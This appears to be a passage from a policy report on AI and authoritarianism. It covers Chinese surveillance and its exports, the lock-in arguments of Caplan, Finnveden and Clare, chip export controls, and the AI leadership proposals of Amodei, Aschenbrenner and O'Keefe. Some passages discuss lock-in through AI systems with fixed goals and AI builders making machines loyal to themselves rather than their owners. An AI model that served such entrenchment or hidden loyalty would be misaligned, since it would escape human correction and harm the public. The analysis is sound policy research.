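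Those numbers show that software can choose targets faster than any network of informers could, but not that it replaced people. In the year from August 2016, the regional government advertised roughly 100,000 security jobs, and it later sent more than a million officials to stay in the homes of Muslim families. Officers typed in much of the platform's data by hand, and many of the app's rules were simple if-then conditions, closer to a checklist than to advanced AI. In Xinjiang the government expanded surveillance and its workforce together, the opposite of the hiring pattern in *AI-tocracy*.

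The two findings can both be true. The main analysis in *AI-tocracy* excludes contracts signed by provincial-level governments, which make up almost 40% of Xinjiang's security AI contracts. The study mostly describes ordinary policing in the rest of China, where the government wants to prevent protests cheaply. In Xinjiang, the government wanted to remake a whole society and was willing to pay for the staff to do it.

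### Censorship and language models

Censorship also takes a lot of labour. In 2018, after regulators criticised it, the Chinese news app Toutiao announced that it would increase its content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. Keyword filters help, but users evade them with puns, images and coded stories. A language model can recognise what a post means even when it contains no banned word.

There is some evidence that Chinese organisations are trying to use language models for censorship and surveillance. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported on a leaked dataset of 133,000 examples, with entries as recent as December 2024, built to help a language model find politically sensitive posts. The topics included pollution, fraud, labour disputes and Taiwan. Nobody has established who built the system or how well it worked. A month earlier, OpenAI had banned a group of accounts that were using ChatGPT to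 write sales material and fix code for a tool that monitored social media. The users claimed that the tool sent reports of protests in Western countries to the Chinese security services, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Both cases are evidence of intent, but neither provides a before-and-after comparison like the one for facial recognition.

Censorship of the models themselves is easier to test. Chinese rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a 2024 technical standard calls for developers to test their models on banks of forbidden questions. In a study published in 2026, the political scientists Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's and Baidu's models refused about a third of them, while the American models refused fewer than 3%. As people get more of their information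 from chatbots, a government that controls the chatbots can keep a subject from coming up at all, instead of deleting posts about it. Governments have less control over open-weight models, which others can retrain. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 to remove the censorship in February 2025, a month after its release.

One useful study of AI propaganda comes from outside China. Morgan Wack and colleagues (2025) studied a website linked to Russian propaganda before and after its operators began using a language model to write articles. The site published more, and American survey respondents found the new articles about as persuasive as the old ones. The operators were addressing foreigners, though, so the result may not apply to people at home, who know who controls their news.

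### Exports of surveillance technology

Anthropic also fears that a Chinese lead would spread the means of repression abroad. For *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), the same four economists compiled records of 1,636 AI trade deals between 2008 and 2021 from company announcements and news reports. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Chinese firms sold to 83 of the world's 100 largest economies, and American firms sold to 57.

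Rich countries buy more of everything, so raw totals are weak evidence of political bias in exports. The economists therefore compared surveillance AI with 16 categories of other advanced goods, such as robots and lasers. Relative to that trade, China was about 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. American exports had no such bias. Self-imposed limits on American sales don't seem to explain the difference. Only 3 of the 23 American companies in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had announced any, and the Chinese pattern existed before the first did so in 2018.

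Purchasing patterns support the view that autocracies and weak democracies buy surveillance AI from China to control protest. When unrest in one of these countries rose by one standard deviation, the chance that it bought the technology from China in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points. Purchases did not rise in the years before unrest. Mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI when unrest rose. Autocracies facing unrest also bought more Chinese weapons, but they did not buy more surveillance AI from the United States.

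The evidence on what happens afterwards is much weaker. Countries that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that the technology caused this, and suggest that governments intent on tightening control both buy the technology and weaken elections. They found a similar but less certain decline where autocracies had bought from American companies. Of the 21 autocracies and weak democracies that imported the most during unrest, 1 later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the other 23. The gap is large, but different outcomes in two or three countries would remove most of it.

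Most of the surveillance AI deals in the study didn't involve Chinese firms, so democracies may not be able to contain this trade just by staying ahead of China. The autocracies and weak democracies in the sample made an average of 8.5 deals each, of which 2.2 were with Chinese firms and 0.8 with American ones. The remaining two-thirds or so were with companies from other countries. Germany was the second-largest exporter of "smart city" systems, which combine cameras and sensors across a whole town. Deal counts don't show how much equipment was sold or how police used it, and the economists know the value of only about 5% of the contracts. But if democracies want to keep surveillance technology from dictators, they will have to regulate their own exporters as well as outcompete China's.

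### The argument for lock-in

Facial recognition might help a regime get through a bad year, but a more extreme argument is that AI could help one last indefinitely. The economist Bryan Caplan made an early version of this argument on Econlib (2005), where he asked whether totalitarian regimes had been short-lived by nature or by luck. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years and ended in military defeat. In China, Deng Xiaoping let people return to fairly normal lives after Mao died. Caplan thought such a regime could last if each leader passed power to an equally committed successor. But future leaders learn about the freer and richer countries outside, and many of them lose faith in the system.

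A totalitarian government without any free neighbours would therefore be far more durable. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) considered what would happen if such a government ruled the whole world. Quoting the chapter on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance, which he called a guess, that such a government will emerge in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He also warned that people who want a world government to manage global dangers could be preparing the way for a worse danger.

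Caplan's reasoning counts against giving any global body as much power as the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946 would have had. It also gives free countries a strong reason to stay independent and prosperous, but they could do that without being ahead of everyone else in AI.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, make a much larger claim. They consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. They argue that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for "at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". The argument runs roughly as follows:

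1. Founders can store their goals digitally, in detail, and error correction keeps the record from decaying. A written constitution leaves gaps for later judges to fill, but a stored AI system that understood the founders could be consulted on cases they never imagined.
2. AI systems do the work of officials, police and soldiers. They don't age, and the institution can compare them with stored originals and replace any whose goals have drifted.
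3. Copies in many places protect the system from natural disasters.
4. The institution becomes strong enough that no outsider or rebel can overthrow it.

Finnveden and colleagues discuss how AI could remove the ways in which regimes have ended: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, rebellion, and social or technological change. Clare (2024), in *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, applies similar reasoning to dictatorships. AI could give a regime a decisive military or economic advantage over foreign rivals, and surveillance could suppress dissent before it spreads. A dying ruler could avoid a succession problem by leaving power to an AI system with his ideology and aims.

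Finnveden and colleagues argue only that lock-in is feasible, and they assume that someone has already built AGI that reliably pursues the goals it is given. Clare calls the risk significant but low-probability, and thinks a single totalitarian power is unlikely to dominate the world. Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, admitted in *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, that lock-in was one of the weaker parts of his case and that his treatment of it had been "pretty hand-wavy". At the time he could point only to informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote the study with Finnveden. That study fills in the technical argument but gives no further reason to think the political conditions for lock-in are likely.

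### Objections

Dictators have more to fear from other members of the elite than from popular uprisings. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings removed 32. Facial recognition in the streets does little to protect a ruler from a general or a party secretary with his own guards. A ruler can also spy on the elite, but then the people who run the surveillance become a danger to him. In Chongqing, the police chief Wang Lijun built a wiretapping operation for the local party leader, Bo Xilai, and according to press reports in 2012 it intercepted a call to China's president, Hu Jintao. AI might make such a system easier to run with a few trusted people, which would reduce the number of possible traitors but make each one more powerful.

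The objection is much weaker if AI systems replace the guards and spies. A general could not stage a coup with troops that are machines loyal to the ruler. But whoever builds and updates those machines could make them loyal to himself instead. Finnveden and colleagues treat checking an AI system's loyalty as a problem in its own right. A democracy whose government relies on such machines faces the same danger.

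Dictatorships can suffer from poor information because officials have reasons to hide bad news. During China's Great Leap Forward, local leaders reported huge harvests while people starved, and the central government kept collecting grain. Software doesn't automatically solve this problem. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a computerised system for hospitals to report infectious diseases directly to Beijing, but when a new coronavirus appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, local officials discouraged doctors from entering cases. Camera footage is harder for officials to suppress than doctors' reports, but it shows people's movements rather than their opinions.

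Language models could make the problem worse. They learn to recognise discontent from what people write, and frightened people stop expressing it. Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that an autocrat who relies on AI could end up misled by his own propaganda, because the AI learns from people he has taught to lie. This would make a regime more likely to blunder, but regimes can survive blunders, as Mao's did after a famine that killed tens of millions of people.

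*Control of the AI.* A ruler who wants to replace disobedient people with machines needs machines that obey. In 2017 the Chinese company Tencent withdrew two chatbots from its messaging service after one answered "no" when asked whether it loved the Communist Party. Developers have since become much better at preventing such answers, as the refusals that Pan and Xu measured show. But making a chatbot avoid a subject is far easier than making an AI system safe to trust with an army or a succession, and a dictator who gets that wrong may not have a chance to correct it. Research that makes AI follow its owner's intentions more reliably would help dictators as well as democracies. If nobody solves this problem, lock-in becomes less likely, but other disasters become more likely.

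*Some surveillance works worse than advertised.* Much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from companies trying to sell them and from governments that want citizens to feel watched. In 2018 a camera system in Ningbo publicly identified Dong Mingzhu, a well-known businesswoman, as a jaywalker after detecting her face in an advertisement on a passing bus. The finding that cameras alone had no measurable effect on unrest also suggests that some police departments wasted their money. Still, an inaccurate system can frighten people. The platform in Xinjiang flagged people for using too much electricity, and its mistakes hurt them, not the government.

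## 2019 to January 2025: rules agreed among democracies and limits on chip exports

Between 2019 and January 2025, American companies built most of the leading AI models and designed nearly all the chips that trained them. The United States and its allies wrote several sets of principles for AI, one treaty and a series of increasingly strict export controls. China endorsed some of the principles, which were not binding. It had no say in the export controls that constrained it and received nothing in return for them.

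### Principles that China endorsed

On 22 May 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, with five principles and five recommendations for governments. CR International's *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence adopted & inspirational for G20* lists the first signatories as the OECD's 36 members plus Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica, Peru and Romania.

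The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) sets out broad principles. AI should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and democratic values, and be safe and secure throughout its life. People should be able to understand and challenge its results, and those who build or run it should be accountable for how it works. The document also recommends that governments fund research, support shared infrastructure, adapt their regulations, prepare workers and cooperate with each other.

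On 9 June 2019, ministers from the G20, a group of large economies that includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, adopted nearly the same text as the OECD's at a meeting in Japan. Their annex (G20, 2019) kept the OECD's call to respect "the rule of law, human rights and democratic values". China's government endorsed those words while its police in Xinjiang were using software to pick out people for internment.

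An OECD recommendation has no legal force, but it is a political commitment that members expect each other to do their best to carry out. The G20 version commits governments to less. G20 ministers called the principles non-binding in their statement, as did G20 leaders in their Osaka declaration later that month. In the annex, the G20 "supports" the five principles but only "takes note of" the recommendations, which are the part addressed to governments. The annex also omits the OECD's instruction that one of its committees report on how members put the text into practice. G20 ministers later promised to advance the principles "in accordance with national priorities" (Eye of Riyadh, *G20 Digital Economy Ministers Agree to Realize Digital Technologies*), which left each government to decide what the principles required.

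This is somewhat encouraging for supporters of an open club, since a mostly democratic group wrote a text that outsiders adopted almost word for word. But China's access to technology did not depend on endorsing the text, so its endorsement is weak evidence that an authoritarian government would accept a rule that limited its police or army. The text had more effect among democracies. The EU, for example, based the definition of an AI system in its 2024 AI Act on the OECD's.

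### Partnerships, a treaty and a summit

Fifteen founding members, including the United States, the EU, India and Singapore, launched the Global Partnership on AI in June 2020. It was open to governments that endorsed the OECD principles, but China did not join. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, presented American membership as a way to counter China's misuse of technology. The partnership had no power to make rules. Its expert groups wrote reports and ran small projects, and in 2024 it merged with the OECD's work on AI.

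The G7 countries (the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain, France, Italy and Canada) and the EU began the Hiroshima process in May 2023. That October they published guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing the most advanced systems. Both draw on the OECD principles, according to JD Supra's *AI Watch*. Under the code, developers should test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect model weights from theft and report publicly on what their systems can do. The code is voluntary, has no penalties and contains no specific rules for military use.

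The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, produced the only treaty. It opened its convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed that day (Council of Europe, 2024). Three non-members, the United States, Canada and Japan, had helped negotiate it. Russia had no part because the Council had expelled it in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine. The convention binds only the states that ratify it and needs five ratifications to take effect. According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law and does not expressly regulate the economic side of AI.

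Under Article 3.2, a state need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests. Other exemptions cover national defence and research on systems that are not yet in use. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) notes that the security exemption applies whatever type of organisation does the work, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an intelligence agency. ECNL (2023), a European group that works on civil society law, had objected to such an exemption during the negotiations. It argued that human rights treaties already let governments restrict rights for national security if the restriction has a clear basis in law and is necessary and proportionate.

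The convention says that exempt activities should still comply with international human rights law, but the exemption makes the convention much less useful as a model for terms that democracies might offer to China. The Chinese government describes its surveillance in Xinjiang as counter-terrorism, and a government that joined the convention could use the same label to claim the exemption. The EU's AI Act is stricter and applies to any company that sells AI in the EU, including Chinese ones, but it also excludes military and national security uses.

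Countries that did not take part in negotiating the convention can join if the Council invites them (European Commission, 2025). But existing parties must agree to the invitation unanimously, so a country that meets the standards still lacks the right to join that an open club would have to give it.

Britain, by contrast, invited China to the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, despite objections from some British politicians. China, the United States, Saudi Arabia and 25 other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, along with the EU. The signatories warned that the most advanced models could cause catastrophic harm, through deliberate misuse or by accident, and promised to study the risks together, but the declaration had no legal force. The summit also commissioned an international scientific report. Two weeks before the summit, China had published its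 own Global AI Governance Initiative.

On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test new models before release. Governments had been willing to name the dangers of AI alongside China, but they kept the testing of models to a group of partners that did not include China. China was also absent from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which the United States convened a year later with nine other members, including Kenya and Singapore.

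### Proposals for an alliance

Some Americans wanted a more formal coalition of democracies. In *Foreign Affairs* in late 2020, Jared Cohen, then at Google, and Richard Fontaine, head of the Center for a New American Security, proposed a "T-12" of technologically advanced democracies. Its members would share information about threats, coordinate investment and agree on export controls and technical standards. The proposed members included India, which V-Dem reclassified as an electoral autocracy a few months later.

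The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created in 2018, made similar proposals in its final report of March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and its members included executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, all of which stood to gain from government support for American AI. The commission recommended a coalition of allies on emerging technology and said the United States should stay at least two generations ahead of China in making advanced chips. To keep that lead, it wanted the American, Dutch and Japanese governments to deny China the most advanced chipmaking machines.

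The Commission thought the United States could compete with China and still reach agreements with it. It proposed a regular high-level dialogue with the Chinese government on technology, and it urged the United States to seek Chinese and Russian commitments that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of that decision. American chip controls on China had been in force for two years by then. They did not prevent this narrow understanding, but there is no good evidence that they helped to produce it.

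These proposals did not produce an alliance with a charter and fixed members. The United States and the EU set up a Trade and Technology Council in 2021, which discussed AI standards and export controls but could not bind either side. The Commission's advice on chipmaking machines had more effect.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control agency, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), also covered computers containing such chips and equipment for making the chips. It required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips, and it applied to many chips made abroad with American technology. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls on chipmaking machines in 2023.

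At first, a chip needed an export licence for China if it reached two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed at which it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia's A100 reached both. The company soon began selling the A800 to China, which had the same processing power but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The sales were legal because this speed was below the second threshold.

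In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's revised rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The strictest controls apply to any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and to any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 that packs enough of that performance into each square millimetre. The density condition stops buyers from getting round the limit by combining many smaller chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second. This gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 at which a looser set of restrictions began.

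The 2023 revision also required licences for exports to more than forty other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. In December 2024 the Bureau extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

The Bureau said it wanted to keep advanced computing from the Chinese military and intelligence services, which could use it to design weapons, speed up military decisions and watch citizens without regard for human rights. The controls could do little to limit surveillance, because China was already strong in facial recognition. Three weeks before the 2022 rule, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had described a broader purpose, saying that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain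 technologies.

Neither rule set out anything China could do to regain access. Like CoCom, the controls supplied only the first half of a lead-first order.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

A week before Biden left office, his administration's Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule that sorted countries into three groups and set conditions on most of the world's access to AI chips. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* calls it possibly the most ambitious exercise of technological statecraft in modern history, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes it as an attempt to turn AI exports into formal diplomatic leverage.

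| Group | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Taiwan and ten EU members | No licence for companies based in the group that certify how they will use the chips | No licence for companies based in the group that meet security conditions |
| Middle | All others, including Switzerland, Poland, India and Saudi Arabia | Licences normally granted up to a national cap and refused beyond it | Licences normally refused to local companies |
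| Third | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under American arms embargoes, plus Macau | Licences normally refused | Licences normally refused |

The controls on model weights covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. They exempted open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, so a strong open-weight model from China would have loosened the American controls. Customers could still use the most advanced models remotely. But companies in the first group had to promise not to rent outsiders enough computing power to train a model above the threshold, which would have partly closed the rental loophole.

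Each country in the middle group could receive chips with a combined TPP of 790 million from 2025 to 2027. One Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of the time, performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the cap converts as follows:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP per chip

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 = 50,000 chips

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the same figure. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI installed 100,000 H100s in a single data centre in Memphis, twice as many as the cap would have allowed a whole country.

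A government in the middle group could double its national cap, to roughly 100,000 chips according to Perkins Coie, by giving the United States suitable assurances about protecting the chips. A buyer in the group could also import about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence.

A company that passed a security review could become a "validated end user", with its own allowance in each country. The allowance was equivalent to about 40,000 H100s in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. The review covered ownership, cybersecurity, supply chains and staff, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Companies based in the first group could apply for one approval covering sites around the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power inside the group and could put no more than 7% in any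 one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States.

The Bureau said that its allowances for validated companies from the middle group represented clusters of chips about 12 months, or one generation, behind those it expected developers to need for the most advanced models. American law had rarely set out so plainly who would have access first, how far ahead they would be, and on what terms others would follow.

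The terms had little to do with democracy. The Bureau chose the first group because it had protections against diverting chips to adversaries and its firms were likely to use AI in ways that served shared security and foreign policy interests. All eighteen foreign members were democracies, but so were many countries in the middle group. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes the eighteen as allies that had explicitly sided with Washington over China. Saudi Arabia could have doubled its cap by protecting chips, without having to release political prisoners.

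China had no way to leave the third group. Like Atoms for Peace, the rule could have shown whether other countries would accept American terms, but not whether America's main rival would.

### Objections from allies and industry

The rule put 17 of the EU's 27 members in the middle group. European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said on the day it was published that letting the EU buy advanced chips without limits was in America's interest. Rhodium Group warned that the division would fracture the EU's internal market. A cloud company could have expanded freely in Germany but would have faced a national cap or a security review in Poland, although both countries belong to NATO and the same customs union.

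*Computational Resource Control*, a paper from the Indian defence institute IDSA, observed that middle countries would have to align their policies with American export policy to get more computing power. It also found the method for setting the national allocations unclear. Every middle country had the same cap, so India, with 1.4 billion people, could import no more under it than Iceland.

National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) reports that American technology companies had warned that the regulation would disrupt their business. Nvidia called the rule misguided. Oracle, whose chief executive had sat on the National Security Commission that recommended denying China chipmaking machines, called it one of the most destructive rules ever to hit the industry. Anthropic supported it and asked the government to reduce the number of chips that middle countries could import without a licence.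 Each company's position matched its commercial interest, since Nvidia would have lost sales, Oracle wanted to build data centres abroad, and Anthropic competes with foreign developers.

Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* argued more broadly that the rule would weaken the position it was meant to protect. Critics feared that countries unable to get enough American chips would buy Chinese ones and stay with Chinese suppliers. This danger was greater in the long run than before 2027, because Huawei could not make enough chips even for China. But a cap gives foreign governments a reason to fund alternatives, which they might keep even if the United States later relaxed its terms.

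One earlier deal suggests that some governments would have accepted conditions. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, after G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. The American and Emirati governments took part in the negotiations, and the companies gave them binding assurances about security. The deal did not require the United Arab Emirates, a closed autocracy, to change how it governs. It is also a single case, involving a small, rich country that badly wanted American chips.

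The Diffusion Rule never produced evidence on a larger scale. Shortly before the compliance deadline of 15 May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

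## 2024: proposals for democracies to lead first and offer terms later

Since October 2022 the United States had withheld its best AI chips from China without offering any way to regain access. In 2024 three former OpenAI employees published ideas for such an offer. All three wanted the United States and its allies to lead in AI and use that lead to set rules for others, but they differed over what to ask of China and when.

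### Amodei's entente

Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* mainly describes the good that "powerful AI" could do, such as defeating most diseases and speeding up growth in poor countries. He is less hopeful about politics, because he sees no strong reason to think AI will favour democracy by itself and expects it to improve propaganda and surveillance. He therefore wants democracies to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives, so that authoritarian states cannot overpower them and so that they can prevent human rights abuses inside those states.

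His "current guess" at how to do this is the entente. Amodei credits the name to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American research organisation. The plan has six steps:

1. A coalition of democracies secures its supply chain for AI.
2. It scales quickly, which means training ever larger models on ever more compute.
3. It blocks or delays its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
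4. It uses its AI to gain "robust military superiority", which Amodei calls the stick.
5. It offers the benefits of AI, the carrot, to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy.
6. The remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off taking the same bargain. They give up competing with the democracies, receive the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent.

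China would probably come last, after most other countries had accepted the offer. Amodei compares it to Atoms for Peace, and he intends his third step to keep China from being as self-sufficient as the Soviet Union was then.

The coalition's advantage could be temporary at first, but Amodei hopes democracies could make it last. He calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the democracies without a serious rival. He admits this would be very difficult and require extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance incentives and threats. He doesn't say how large the lead must be, which countries count as democracies, or how the coalition would know that a rival had stopped competing.

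Amodei's hopes for what would follow the bargain make it harder for an authoritarian government to accept. He wants democracies to use their better AI to win an "information war" and to open channels of information that autocracies cannot block. He imagines every citizen carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, an activist who helped bring down the Serbian ruler Slobodan Milošević. A Chinese leader who read the essay could conclude that the deal would bring medicine and growth but later lead to an uprising.

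At least one supporter, Corr (2025), read the plan that way and liked it. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* specified terms that Amodei had left open. China would receive AI's benefits only if it stopped aggression against Taiwan, Japan and India and in the South China Sea. AI would then defeat Chinese censorship, and citizens would build a movement strong enough to win democratic reforms. Corr thinks the benefits could be so great that autocracies might lift censorship voluntarily. But most of the benefits would go to citizens, while the rulers who have to accept the deal could lose power and perhaps their freedom.

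Amodei also leaves unclear what the coalition would withhold from a country that refused. Elsewhere in the essay, he calls it a moral imperative that poor countries share in AI's benefits, and he guesses that perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest within five to ten years. He doesn't say whether access to a new malaria vaccine, for example, would depend on a government's support for the coalition. Such a condition would punish sick people for their government's foreign policy, but without it the coalition would have much less to offer in exchange for support.

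### Aschenbrenner's government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, shortly after leaving OpenAI. He also founded an investment firm focused on AI, so he had money at stake in his forecasts. He expected superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, to follow soon after AI reached human level, possibly around 2027.

Aschenbrenner's essay *The Free World Must Prevail* uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991, but the American-led coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in weapons technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, and 292 of its troops died, compared with 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because billions of AIs would do decades of military research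 in that time. Nobody can test this yet, and armies would also have to build, buy and learn to use what the AIs invent. He assumes robot factories would make that fast.

He thought an American lead was not guaranteed, because China could build power stations faster than the United States, steal algorithms or whole models from poorly guarded American labs, and quite possibly make good enough chips in large numbers within a few years. If Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's output is right, China has not yet made such chips in large numbers.

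In *IV. The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of developing advanced AI by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge, more or less voluntarily, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The legal arrangement might look like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing. In late 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still separate companies.

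Aschenbrenner presents the project mainly as a forecast, but he also argues for it. He thinks no private company could protect its models against a determined Chinese effort to steal them. He doesn't want a chief executive to command what would be the world's most powerful weapon, and he doubts that competing companies would slow down when safety required it. He also expects only a government could lead a coalition and enforce rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

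This requires a great deal of trust in one government. Aschenbrenner relies on the American constitution, the courts and norms such as generals refusing illegal orders, and he wants the government in charge "regardless of the Administration". Those checks can weaken quickly, as V-Dem's figures for 2025 suggest. Aschenbrenner himself warns that perfectly obedient robot soldiers would free a dictator from the risk of a coup, but an American president with the same soldiers would no longer need the generals whose refusal is supposed to protect the country.

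Aschenbrenner is more specific than Amodei about the size of the lead. He calls a two-year lead healthy and says a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. He argues that developers may have to stop at a critical moment, say for six months, to make sure they can control the next system. That delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead but would turn a two-month lead into a four-month deficit, so in the second case the United States probably wouldn't stop.

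He calls the idea of a safety treaty before then "fanciful". He argues that if a few months' advantage could decide everything, each side would be tempted to cheat with a secret crash programme and would fear that the other was already doing so. He contrasts this with the nuclear reductions that began in the 1980s, when both superpowers kept thousands of warheads and a little cheating would have changed nothing.

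The United States would make China an offer once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win". It would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, and China would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of the technology. Aschenbrenner expects China to agree because it would have no other option, though he recognises that a losing rival might attack instead.

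He calls this the path the United States took with nuclear weapons and the only one "that's been shown to work". But the United States never got such a deal from its main rival, since the Soviet Union helped write the Non-Proliferation Treaty as an equal.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the forecast itself. It mainly argues that treating AI as a matter of national survival makes the dangerous world Aschenbrenner describes more likely. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century governments failed to remove threats to all humanity because they kept treating them as threats to the nation. It's hard to measure how much Aschenbrenner's essays can affect a government. But Chinese officials can read them too, and a plan to win decisively and then dictate terms gives them a reason to speed up.

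### O'Keefe's conditional supply of chips

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a plan that looks more like a treaty organisation than a race. Its members would make three commitments: to regulate advanced AI at home to prevent catastrophes, to share its benefits widely, and to coordinate to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments. Without the third, a country with lax laws could attract developers away from members' regulation, and everyone would bear the risk.

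The safety rules would require developers to test advanced models before release, but only for specific dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The agreement would not cover models without such abilities, which each country could regulate as it liked. Governments would find the relevant developers by monitoring the companies that sell large amounts of computing power.

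O'Keefe wants compliance to determine supply. The mechanism would work roughly as follows:

1. Members negotiate common standards through a central organisation, and each writes them into its own law.
2. Experts from the organisation inspect how well each member enforces the rules, and members also review one another. Powerful members add what their intelligence services find.
3. Members in good standing keep their access to advanced chips and software, and many also receive a share of the benefits.
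4. A member that breaks the rules risks expulsion, and the others then cut it off.

The United States and its allies could do this because, by O'Keefe's figures, they contribute more than 90% of the value of the semiconductor supply chain. He compares the first version of the organisation to CoCom, but he would extend the controls beyond chips and machines to cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models. He also wants formal procedures to restrain the more powerful members, including the United States.

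Expulsion would hurt a country slowly if it already had the chips. O'Keefe warns that a state could collect computing hardware and model weights as its share of the benefits and then leave. Members could not take back cash or the skills they had taught its engineers either. Mechanisms built into chips might one day stop unapproved uses after a sale, but O'Keefe considers these speculative.

He leaves open whether only democracies could join. He would like to admit most states that accept the package, and he thinks some dangers from AI cross political divides. He also has a practical reason to consider admitting China. If China built an independent chip industry, threatening to cut off its chip supply would have little effect, and the agreement would be seriously weakened without China.

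### How the terms differ

| | Amodei | Aschenbrenner | O'Keefe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | A coalition of democracies, working closely with AI companies | The American government, with democratic allies | The United States and the allies that control the chip supply |
| What they withhold | Chips and chipmaking equipment | Chips, algorithms and model weights | Chips, large-scale cloud computing and the weights of high-risk models |
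| What they offer | The benefits of AI and no war with a stronger coalition | Peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference | Access to models and computing, technical help and cash |
| What they ask | Help in promoting democracy, and an end to competition from rivals | Safety norms and limits on the spread of superintelligence | Safety regulation, benefit-sharing and help with enforcement |
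| When rivals may join | When isolation and military weakness make the bargain attractive | When the United States is clearly going to win | Possibly from the start, if they meet the standards |
| What happens if they refuse | They stay isolated and face a superior military | They fall permanently behind, and American power backs the rules | They lose access to the most advanced chips and models |

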